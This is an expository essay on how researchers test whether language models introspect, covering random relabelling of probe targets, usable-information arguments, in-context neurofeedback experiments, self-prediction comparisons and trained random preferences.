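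If a property divides the sentences into two equal groups whose projections differ by g, it contributes a variance of g²/4. Suppose half of the sentences are long and half mention a relative, with g = 4 for length and g = 0.4 for mentioning a relative. The variances are 4 and 0.04, so many components could rank between the two. But if nothing else varied along the direction for mentioning a relative, splitting the projections at their median would still separate the sentences about relatives from the rest, and a model could learn that rule from the text.

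A late component can also contain leftover parts of several properties, because it must be at right angles to all the earlier ones. If a model represented tense and negation along directions 60 degrees apart, no two components could match both. One component might capture tense, and a later one would capture only the part of negation at right angles to tense. Its labels would correlate loosely with negation, which might be enough for the model to do better than chance.

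Another option is to draw the target direction at random, for example by drawing each of its 4,096 numbers from a normal distribution. This requires neither labels nor a probe, but the projection still depends heavily on whatever varies most among the hidden states. Suppose the first principal component explains 25% of the variance in the hidden states, and a direction gives equal weight to every component. The first component then also explains 25% of the variance in the projection, so their correlation is √0.25 = 0.5. If both are roughly normally distributed, their median-split labels will agree for about two-thirds of the sentences. A model that could guess the first component's labels from the text would therefore guess the random direction's labels correctly much more often than chance.

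Shuffled labels should reduce this problem. If the first component followed sentence length, a direction that relied on it would sort the sentences by length, which would not match the shuffled labels. A probe that fits those labels closely has to rely mostly on many smaller components. How closely it fits depends on its training, such as whether there is a penalty on large weights.

| Method | What the researcher randomises | Who has to learn the labels | What a low score means |
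|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | The labels used to train the probe | The language model, from examples | The original success probably depended on meaning; the model may lack access to its hidden states or be unable to learn the rule |
| Control task | One tag for each distinct word | The probe, through training | The probe memorises poorly, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the hidden states |
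| Permutation test | The pairing of labels with items | Nobody | Low scores on shuffled labels are normal; a real score no higher than these may be luck |
| Random labels in the prompt | The labels in the examples, but not the correct answers | Nobody | The model needed correct examples to do the task |
| Late principal component | Nothing | The language model, from examples | The direction is hard to learn, because of its meaning, its low variance or a lack of access |
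| Random direction | The direction itself | The language model, from examples | The model could not learn the rule, even though the labels may partly follow the early components |

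## Can a label made from hidden states be made unpredictable from the text?

In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues gave a formal condition for a test of privileged access. The text should carry little information about the label, and the hidden state should carry a lot. They intended random relabelling to meet this condition, and claimed in a footnote that it brings the information the text carries about the label close to zero. But if a model computes its hidden states from the text alone, no choice of target direction can do this. In the later version, they state the condition in words, saying that the labels must be determined by something in the hidden states that is "not recoverable from the input alone". This has the same problem if it means that nobody could recover that something even in principle, but it makes sense if it means that a particular observer couldn't.

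### Why the text carries as much information as the hidden state

The entropy of a label, H(y), measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone has seen the sentence. If a share p of the sentences have the label 1, it is:

H(y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split gives 1 bit, and a 70/30 split gives 0.88 bits. The mutual information between the text t and the label is the amount by which knowing the text reduces this uncertainty:

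I(t; y) = H(y) − H(y | t)

A language model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the text through a fixed series of operations, so h = f(t). The researcher then computes the label from the hidden state, so y = g(h) = g(f(t)). Someone who knew both functions could work out the label from the text with no uncertainty, which means that H(y | t) = 0. The same is true of the hidden state, so H(y | h) = 0, and therefore:

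I(t; y) = H(y) = I(h; y)

After random relabelling, a median split still produces labels with 1 bit of entropy, and the text and the hidden state both contain all of that information. Giving 99% of the sentences the same label would reduce the information about the label in the text, but it would reduce the information in the hidden state by the same amount.

Shuffling makes the labels of the 900 training sentences unrelated to what those sentences mean, but the language model only has to predict the labels of new sentences. Those labels come from projecting the new sentences' hidden states onto the fitted direction, and they still depend completely on the text.

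An observer's ignorance of the direction doesn't make the label harder to predict from the text than from the hidden state. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin to choose between a direction and its exact opposite, and keeps the result secret. Neither the text nor the hidden state then carries any information about the label, because neither reveals the result of the toss. Uncertainty about the direction always lowers the information in both equally, and examples in the prompt raise it equally.

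An appendix to the first version expresses the label as a function of the text and relies on how the text interacts with the model's weights. That interaction could separate the two quantities if the weights varied. For example, if a researcher picked one of several models at random, the same sentence might get a 1 from one model and a 0 from another, and the text wouldn't reveal which model was running. But the model stays the same in these experiments, so an observer can learn from labelled examples how it treats different sentences.

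The claim by Pimentel and colleagues that hidden states contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does rests on a parallel argument. For a grammatical label T, supplied by people, they compare what the sentence S reveals with what the hidden states of BERT, a language model from 2018, reveal:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The first inequality holds because processing a sentence cannot add information about anything else. The second holds if someone could, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives identical vectors to two tokens in different contexts, which is plausible if we ignore the limited precision of computers. Under this assumption, the two quantities are equal.

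The argument about introspection doesn't need to assume that different sentences always have different average hidden states. Two sentences could in theory have the same average, but they would then get the same label, because the researcher computes the label from that average.

### Adding something that does not come from the text

The equality no longer holds if something other than the text affects the hidden states. For example, a researcher could toss a coin before each trial, add a fixed vector to the hidden states if it lands heads, and use the result as the label. The text would carry no information about the label, but the altered hidden states could carry up to 1 bit. Concept injection works this way, using a vector that stands for a concept. Singh and colleagues accept that this method requires privileged access by design.

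A researcher could also make the labels harder to predict from the text by adding random noise to the hidden states before computing the labels. Suppose the noise made up three-quarters of the variance of the projection, and the noise and the text's contribution were both normally distributed. An observer who knew exactly how the model processes text would then get only about two-thirds of the labels right, while a model that could read its noisy hidden states could get all of them right.

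The noise has to be present in the run in which the model answers. The Belief Dominance labels came from replies the models had written earlier. If chance affected the wording of those replies, the question alone would not fully determine the label. But this wouldn't give the model an advantage over an observer, because its hidden states in the later run contain no record of that randomness.

### Information that an observer can use

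Random relabelling involves neither noise nor added vectors, so only an observer with limited abilities can find its labels hard to predict from the text. Mutual information doesn't account for such limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. If the encryption key is public, someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted version carries as much information about the message's topic as the original. Someone with limited computing power would learn far more about the topic from the original.

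To capture the difference, they restrict the observer to a set of predictors, V. Each predictor f reads the text and assigns a probability to each label, and f[t](y) is the probability it assigns to the correct one. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these predictors can achieve:

H_V(y | t) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[t](y)

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predictors from V that don't see the text:

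I_V(t → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | t)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V is narrower, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. The layers of a language model may do something similar when they turn text into hidden states from which a simple classifier can read a property. Pimentel and colleagues had called for a rigorous account of how easily a probe can extract information, and said the work of Xu and colleagues might provide one.

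Their own measurements show why such an account matters. In Turkish, a probe on BERT's hidden states left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while a probe on ordinary word embeddings left only 0.23. This would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's hidden states are in principle enough to identify the word. But the probes had to learn from limited data, and the word embeddings were easier to learn from.

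The condition that Singh and colleagues wanted is possible if it is defined in terms of usable information. Suppose relabelling produces an even split of labels, and a layer-0 probe predicts 55% of them correctly, giving its answer a probability of 0.55 each time. The text then contains about 0.007 bits of usable information about the label for that kind of probe. At 80% accuracy, with matching confidence, it would contain 0.28 bits. A logistic regression on the later hidden states can represent the relabelling rule exactly, so the usable information for that regression is close to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same possibility for hidden states, which can contain a lot of information about a property but little that a simple predictor can use.

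The definition assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in V, however many examples that takes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that usable information therefore doesn't measure how quickly an observer can learn from examples. This matters in the reporting task, where the language model sees at most a few hundred examples. A layer-0 probe trained on a million sentences might do well on a relabelled target, but that wouldn't explain how a language model learned it from 400. A fair comparison has to fix the number of examples as well as the set of predictors.

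Small samples also make usable information hard to measure. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when someone estimates it from N examples, and one term in that limit is:

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here, B is the largest absolute value allowed for the logarithm of a predicted probability, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With 400 sentences, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.7 bits, while a label with two values has at most 1 bit. In practice, a researcher has to test the predictors on new sentences and repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary.

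### The cost criterion

Singh and colleagues base their requirement of privileged access on a criterion that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this criterion, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A correct report isn't enough, and neither is doing better than one particular outside model.

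Song and colleagues tested introspection in language models by having them reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, while at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. The models could appear to introspect under a weaker definition but failed the stricter test.

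A model could succeed at this task without privileged access. Temperature takes effect only after the last layer has produced its scores, so it affects the hidden states only through the tokens that are sampled. If a model writes a bizarre sentence and reports on that basis that its temperature was high, anyone who reads the sentence can draw the same conclusion. The model might still have an advantage in principle, because it can calculate the probability it assigned to each token, while another model can only estimate it. Under the cost criterion, that advantage counts only if it makes the model's reports more reliable.

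Singh and colleagues suggest that their own results also look like successes but fail the test. The layer-0 probe matched the language models with far less computation. Given the average of a sentence's embeddings, the trained probe needs about 4,000 multiplications to predict the sentence's label, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion per token.

### Choosing the observer

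The layer-0 probe is a weak observer because it ignores word order and context. A small neural network that processes the words in order could do better, but it would have to learn English from a few hundred sentences. A classifier trained on sentence vectors from a separate language model would be a better choice, because that model already represents the difference between "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man".

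A more demanding test compares the original model with another language model of similar size, given the same prompt with the same sentences and scores. The second model understands the text and has to learn the rule from the same examples, but it can't read the hidden states that determined the labels. If it does as well as the original model, the original model's success is not evidence of privileged access. If it does worse, it may just be worse at reading or at learning from examples, so researchers should compare several models, including some that are generally more capable than the original.

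In these experiments, the third party should have the text and the examples but not the model's weights. With the weights, it could run a copy of the model on the new sentence, record the hidden states, project them onto the target direction and get every label right. This would take less computation than having the original model read hundreds of examples first. No report could be more reliable, so the criterion based on computation would rule out privileged access from the start.

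Even with a well-chosen observer, comparing overall accuracy can hide what the model contributes. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A probe on this hidden state would be less accurate than one on the word's embedding, because most words aren't ambiguous, but the hidden state would still contain information the embedding lacks.

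They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, then subtract the first score from the second. They tested this on ELMo, which has two layers above its embeddings. For part of speech, subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe trained on the hidden state alone gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Including the baseline in both probes gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the upper layer added more than the simpler comparison suggested.

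A researcher could use this method to study introspection by treating the language model's answers as the extra input. One predictor would receive only the text, and another would receive the text and the language model's answer. If the answer improved the prediction, the language model would be using something the text predictor had missed, even if the two were equally accurate. The researcher could find where this happens by measuring usable information for each sentence separately. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this per-sentence measure can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. For instance, if the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 without the text and 0.25 with it, the value is log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. A language model with privileged access should often be right on sentences with negative values.

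### How much meaning survives the shuffle

A relabelled target might still be easy to predict from the text, because a direction fitted to meaningless labels can line up with a meaningful property by chance. None of these papers calculates how likely this is, but standard results for ridge regression give a rough estimate. Ridge regression chooses weights that minimise the squared errors on the labels plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

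Suppose the probe trains on n sentences with shuffled labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers. The positions of the sentences along different principal components are uncorrelated, so ridge regression sets the weight for each component separately. For a component with variance s, the weight is:

w = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (n·s + λ)

Here, xᵢ is the position of sentence i along the component, measured from the average, and yᵢ is its shuffled label. The labels have no connection to the positions, so the sum in the numerator is zero on average, and its square is about n·s on average. The average of w² is therefore n·s/(n·s + λ)². For new sentences, the component adds w²·s to the variance of the projection, which on average comes to:

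n·s² / (n·s + λ)²

If the penalty is very strong, λ dominates the denominator and the contribution is proportional to s². A component with variance 100 then contributes 10,000 times as much as one with variance 1. If the penalty is very weak, λ hardly matters, and every component contributes about 1/n, whatever its variance.

A made-up example shows how this affects the labels. The model has one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1, and the probe is trained on 900 sentences. An observer predicts from the text which side of the median a sentence falls on along the large component, and is right 90% of the time. The figures in the table hold if the projections are normally distributed and the observer's errors are unrelated to the differences between the two sets of labels.

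| Penalty λ | Contribution of the large component compared with one small component | Large component's share of the projection's variance | Labels that match the large component's | Observer's accuracy on the relabelled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 to 1 | 1% | 53% | 53% |
| 9,000 | 100 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Extremely large | 10,000 to 1 | 99% | 97% | 87% |

With a strong penalty, random relabelling would almost reproduce the first principal component, whose labels a layer-0 probe predicts well. With λ = 9,000, it would do no better than drawing a direction at random, since both give a ratio of 100 to 1. Only a weak penalty makes the relabelled target clearly less dependent on the large component.

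Singh and colleagues use a logistic regression probe, so these figures don't apply to it exactly, but a penalty has a similar effect. They don't report how strong their penalty was. Such a probe can usually fit all 900 shuffled labels, so without a penalty its weights would keep growing for as long as training continued. Researchers therefore normally use a penalty or stop training early, which also tends to favour the large components. The calculation also assumes that each component varies as much in new sentences as in the training sentences, which is doubtful for the smallest ones.

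The low scores that Singh and colleagues found suggest that little meaning survived the relabelling in practice. If the relabelled targets had closely followed the early components, the language models should have learned them about as well as they learned those components, and they didn't. Leftover meaning would be a bigger problem for a future experiment in which a model succeeded, because the model might have found that meaning in the text.

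Even a very weak penalty doesn't guarantee that the text is useless for predicting the label. Suppose a strong observer could explain 30% of the variance of every component, large or small. It could then explain 30% of the variance of any mixture of them, and would predict about 68% of the labels correctly if it knew the mixture. Spreading the target across many components would only make the mixture harder to learn from examples, for the language model as well as the observer.

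Researchers need to rerun the input-only baseline on the relabelled targets. Singh and colleagues report layer-0 results for the principal components but not for the directions fitted to shuffled labels. The baseline and stronger observers should receive the same examples as the language model and predict the same labels.

Experimenters also need to repeat the shuffle, because some targets will keep more meaning than others. In the example with λ = 9,000, about one shuffle in six would give labels that match the large component's labels on at most 56% of sentences, and about one in twenty would give labels that match on at least 85%. These figures treat a set of labels and the same set with 0 and 1 swapped as equivalent, because a model could learn either rule just as easily.

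The researcher could compare the language model with the observers on each target over, say, a hundred shuffles and see whether it was consistently better. Layer-0 probes take so little compute that the researcher could also try them on thousands of shuffles and choose the targets they find hardest to predict. The researcher could then check on new sentences that these targets are still hard to predict before running the language model.

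## Which other designs stop a model from inferring the target from the text?

Another design keeps the sentence the same throughout, so nothing in it can explain why one score is higher than another. Under random relabelling, the sentences still differ, and each one still determines its own label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki et al., 2026) uses a fixed sentence to test control. The model has to change its own hidden states, whereas in self-report classification it only has to predict labels.

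### Repeating one sentence

The prompt describes a game in which the model has to get the highest score it can but may only reply with one sentence, which the researchers choose. After each reply, they apply a logistic regression probe to the sentence's average hidden state at one layer and tell the model the resulting score. The game lasts 50 turns, and the prompt doesn't explain where the scores come from.

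If p is the probability that the probe gives to label 1, such as positive sentiment, the researchers compute the score in one of two ways:

score that rewards label 1 = 100p, rounded down

score that rewards label 0 = 100 − the score that rewards label 1

In a third version, the score is a random number from 0 to 100. A model that could control its hidden states would push p up when the score rewards label 1 and down when it rewards label 0. Someone reading the conversation would see the same sentence 50 times, each followed by a number, and couldn't tell whether the numbers measured sentiment, morality or something else.

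Li and colleagues had also kept the text constant in one version of their control task, by replacing the model's sentence with one of their own. But their prompt contained labelled examples and told the model to imitate one of the labels. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the model may plan to write something kind or cruel, and that its hidden states may still reflect this plan when the researchers' sentence appears instead. Their own prompt has no examples to imitate.

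They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five layers each, using around 250 sentences from each of three datasets, about sentiment, morality and factual truth. They measured the probe's output on the last turn, and also asked the model directly whether the sentence was, for instance, positive or negative. This makes 120 comparisons between the two ways of scoring. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but it was always small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output.

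Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably control their hidden states. But their correction for multiple tests should keep the expected share of false positives to about 5%, so chance would account for only two or three of the 45 significant results. The feedback must therefore have had some effect.

The score may have worked as praise or criticism. Suppose the probe gives a sentence a p of 0.6. The model sees a score of 60 if the score rewards label 1, and 40 if it rewards label 0. Because the game is about getting high scores, a 60 could make the conversation slightly more cheerful than a 40 would. That could raise the sentiment in the hidden states on the next turn and move the two scores further apart. The probe's output would then differ in the expected direction without the model controlling anything. Aoki and colleagues do not test this, but 24 of the 45 significant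 results came from the sentiment dataset. This explanation is less natural for the eight that came from true and false statements.

The text also varied, because the models wrote the sentence themselves and reproduced it exactly only 93.7% of the time. In a further experiment, the prompt revealed that the score came from a probe on the model's activations. This did not help, and only 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant.

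A model that can read its hidden states could still fail this test, because it might not be able to change them while repeating a sentence. Aoki and colleagues accept this limitation, and designed the test so that success would be evidence of the ability.

### Comparing the model with an outside writer

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, by Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, also includes an experiment in which the text can change. One model, the writer, produces a new sentence each turn. Another, the subject, processes it, and the subject's hidden states determine the score the writer sees. The same model can fill both roles. The writer is instructed to aim for either the highest or the lowest possible score.

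The researchers consider three hypotheses about why a score might move as instructed:

- The writer has learned from the conversation which sentences get high or low scores.
- The subject is also the writer, and uses access to its own hidden states to choose its sentences.
- The subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Only the first hypothesis doesn't require the writer to have access to the subject's hidden states. An outside writer lacks this access, so if a model moves its own scores further than an equally skilled outsider moves them, that is evidence that the model chooses sentences by accessing its hidden states.

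They used 42 ways of computing the score and designed most of them to be hard to guess from the text, citing random relabelling as a similar approach. For some, they drew 100 random directions among principal components of a certain rank and kept the two hardest to predict from simple facts about the words, such as their length, and from the probability the subject model gave the sentence. For others, they used only the part of the hidden state that a linear map could not reconstruct from another model's vector for the same sentence. A third group measured how sharply the hidden state changes direction from one token to the next. Only six of the 42 were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truth.

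The experiment used five models, in every combination of writer and subject. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the instructed direction, compared with sessions in which the scores were random. Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own scores by 11 points, and the other three models had moved theirs by less than one. A 24-point shift is large, because 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences.

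To estimate what an equally skilled outsider would achieve, the researchers fit a simple formula to the 20 pairs in which the writer and the subject were different models:

effect of writer W on subject S ≈ m + a(W) + b(S)

m is the average effect, a(W) is how much better than average the writer is, and b(S) is how much more easily than average the subject's scores move. For example, if m is 5 and a model has an a of 9 and a b of 2, the formula predicts that the model will move its own scores by 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 points. If it moves them by 20, the extra 4 points may come from access to its own hidden states.

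No model had an excess significantly above zero. Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by about as much as their own. The two weakest writers, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 3.1, could not move any model's scores, including Gemma's and Qwen's. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed sentences, their scores should have moved whichever model wrote the sentences. At least part of their success must therefore come from learning which sentences to write.

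This counts against trying to make a target unguessable by choosing an odd direction. Two models learned to move these targets from 20 turns of feedback, even though the targets had passed a filter against simple cues in the text. But their task was easier than self-report classification in one respect, because a model that happens to write a sentence with a good score can keep writing similar ones and never has to predict the score of a sentence someone else chose.

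The comparison could also miss a model that can consult its hidden states, because such a model might do no better than an outsider if trial and error works well enough.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a constant sentence, which excludes the first two hypotheses. They inserted the sentence into the conversation themselves, so it was always exact. They tested ten models on 40 sentences for 30 turns and measured control as:

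(real score − random-feedback score when told to maximise) − (real score − random-feedback score when told to minimise)

The "random-feedback score" is the score the hidden states would have received in a session where the model saw random numbers instead. Suppose a model told to maximise ends at 54 with real feedback and 53 with random feedback, and a model told to minimise ends at 52 and 52.8 respectively. The measure is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8 points. Any drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

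Three of the ten models showed some control. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6 27B at 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.4. The other seven were all within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked did not affect the two Qwen models, but Gemma showed an effect at the end of the session only when given the explanation.

Praise and criticism might matter here too, because a high score indicates success to a model told to maximise and failure to one told to minimise. But only two of the 42 scores came from sentiment probes, and each would have had to differ by about 38 points for the two to produce Qwen3.5's average on their own. A more general concern is that random scores vary more than real ones, which the researchers acknowledge could affect a model differently depending on its instructions.

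The result is the best evidence from these two studies that a model can influence its hidden states without changing the text, but it doesn't show how. The instruction and the scores are also text, and they affect the hidden states of all the text after them. A model might have come to process the sentence in a way that happened to suit the instruction, without reading any of its hidden states. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and persisted, so they had little time to learn by trial and error.

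### Predicting one's own behaviour and another model's

An outside model can also serve as a comparison in reporting tasks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict their own answers. A typical question gives the model the start of a text and asks what the second character of its continuation would be. Other questions ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then check the prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation.

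They trained each model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, and trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour. If the first model learned only from these examples, the second should do about as well. They tested both on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task in general. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, still below Llama's 48.5% on itself. The older GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8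 percentage points.

This design does not hide the target, because the prompt still determines what Llama will write. But a different model can't predict that output as easily, because it has to learn Llama's behaviour from examples, while Llama can use the same weights that produce the behaviour.

A model could predict the second letter of its own next word without looking at any of its own states. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself. This is ordinary text prediction with one more step. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the model works out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", and then takes the second letter, "u". A model that would have written "Everest" gets "v" by the same method.

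The failures fit this explanation. When the question was about a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the models did no better than always giving the most common answer. A long response is hard to simulate before producing the first token. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

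Another experiment makes it less likely that the models had just memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that could predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training changed its answers to other prompts too, but included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that simulated itself would update its predictions automatically.

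In this comparison, Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does just because the two models differ in training data, design and much else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to remove this difference in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared each model with others that were as similar to it as possible, including copies that the makers had trained from a different random starting point.

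They measured what a model knows about language from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. For a pair such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", the direct preference is:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better and measured its stated preference from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". When a question showed both sentences, they asked it again with the order reversed and averaged the results. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a near-identical model.

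Song and colleagues tested 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The main comparison used 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent. Most models could tell good sentences from bad ones by either method, but their stated and direct preferences correlated only weakly, never above 0.25 even within a single model. The correlation was higher between similar models than between very different ones, but a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than similarity alone would predict.

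They found the same when the models chose between two possible next words. Some of these items were nonsense sentences or random sequences of words, which have no right answer. The models were therefore less likely to agree with one another, which should have made self-knowledge easier to detect, but none appeared.

A very similar comparison model makes the test fair, but it also makes an advantage hard to detect. Suppose a model's stated preferences correlate at 0.25 with its own direct preferences, which correlate at 0.95 with the direct preferences of a near-copy. Even if the model reads only its own preferences, its stated preferences will correlate at about 0.24 with the near-copy's (0.25 × 0.95). With 294 sentence pairs, the difference between 0.25 and 0.24 would be easy to miss. Models from the same family but of different sizes leave more room for a difference, and Song and colleagues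 found no self-advantage over those either.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues also found weak performance before training, when only GPT-4o did slightly better than always giving the most common answer. Song and colleagues did no training, and they suggest that the training, together with the lack of a control for similarity, may explain the earlier result. A useful next experiment would apply the training from *Looking Inward* to two copies of one model with different random starting points, and have both predict the first copy's answers. If the first copy predicted them better, the advantage could not come from a difference in design or training data, but it could still come from self-simulation, because even small differences between the copies would sometimes lead them to different answers.

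### Giving a model random preferences

Self-prediction is about what a model will do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ask whether a model can also describe why. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats, and Thor chooses between refrigerators. Each choice involves five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher value:

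value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

For example, suppose Macbeth has a weight of 60 for size and −80 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these respects. A flat with 0.9 for size and 0.8 for ceiling height is worth 54 − 64 = −10. A flat with 0.3 for size and 0.1 for ceiling height is worth 18 − 8 = 10, so Macbeth chooses the small flat with low ceilings, although common sense would suggest the opposite.

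The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The researchers then gave them new choices and used logistic regression to work out which weights they were now using. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making a decision as the character and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They also asked the same questions of the original models, which had not seen the choices.

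| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and the random weights behind its training | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the model used and its own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on new characters with no random weights, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
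| Reports on new characters with no random weights, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

All of these figures are correlations. The original models did badly, so neither common sense nor anything in the question can explain the reports. A correlation of 0.54 is modest, though, because the reports then account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29). After the additional training, they account for a little over half.

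Random relabelling also uses chance to block guesses based on common sense, but Singh and colleagues leave the model as it is, so nothing in its training encouraged it to represent the direction they chose. Plunkett and colleagues instead train their random weights into the model. These weights influence its choices, so the model has something about itself to report and doesn't need to learn a new rule from the prompt. A failure to report the weights would be more informative than a failure after random relabelling, because the researchers can check from the model's choices that it has learned the weights.

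The training also creates the main loophole, because while learning to choose for Macbeth, the model may have learned that Macbeth likes small flats with low ceilings, much as it might learn a fact about a celebrity. When the researchers ask for the weights, it could recall this fact without examining how it makes the choice. The fact might not even be about the model, since every question concerns a character. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect, and take no position on whether the models introspect. Singh and colleagues consider the controls against guessing from the text strong, but they also raise the possibility that the models are recalling stored knowledge.

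Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, hold that a report is introspective only if the internal state it describes helps to cause it. On the stored-fact reading, training causes both the choices and the reports, but the process behind the choices doesn't cause the reports. To tell introspection from a stored fact, researchers could change how the model makes a choice, without further training, and see whether its reports change too. If it kept reporting the old weights, it would be relying on a stored fact.

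The original models are also weak outsiders, because they had no information about the training. An outsider with the 50 training choices for each character could estimate the random weights with a simple regression. The random weights match the weights the model uses much more closely than its reports do (0.84 versus 0.54 for GPT-4o), so the outsider's estimates could probably be more accurate than the reports. If so, the reports would not count as introspection under the definition that Binder and colleagues use, which gives the outsider the model's training data.

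The new characters avoid part of this problem, because the models were not trained on these characters' choices and so could not have stored their preferences. Reports about them improved after the additional training, so the models had learned more than how to recall the random weights. But common sense can help again here, because a model deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer probably relies on ordinary ideas about what people like, and it could report those ideas without examining its own decision. The training may just have taught it to turn them into more accurate numbers. Comparing it with a second model that had the same practice in reporting weights could show how much of the improvement depends on the model describing itself.

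## Would access to hidden states be enough for introspection?

The designs described so far test whether a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. Even if a model passed the hardest of these tests by predicting relabelled targets that no observer could learn, Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection, because they require second-order computation as well as privileged access. Judging whether a film review is positive also depends on hidden states, and predicting a label from an arbitrary direction in those states could be the same kind of task with a less natural target.

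### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues explain second-order computation by comparing it with reflection in programming. Every program uses values stored in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. For example, it might check whether either of two values is stored as text before adding them. Second-order computation in a language model would likewise require some part of the model to represent a fact about the model's hidden states, such as "my normal representation was altered" or "that answer was a guess".

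Accurate reports are not enough to show this. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that depends only on the norm, or length, of a hidden state:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

report "my activations were altered" if ‖h‖ > c

Suppose the hidden states at some layer have a norm of about 10, the threshold c is 15, and a researcher adds a vector of norm 12 at right angles to the hidden state. The new norm is √(100 + 144) ≈ 15.6, so the rule reports the change. The report is true, the intervention caused it, and nobody could have worked it out from the text. But applying the rule is no more self-examination than a fuse blowing when the current is too high. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the rest of the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

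Theories of self-knowledge disagree about whether introspection needs second-order computation. Some hold that people know their own mental states by forming further states about them. The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan describe this as an inner sense that scans the mind, and David Rosenthal as having thoughts about one's thoughts. Peter Carruthers argues instead that we work out what we think the same way we work out what other people think, by interpreting the evidence. Alex Byrne calls self-knowledge "transparent", meaning that I find out whether I believe it will rain by considering the weather rather than my mind.

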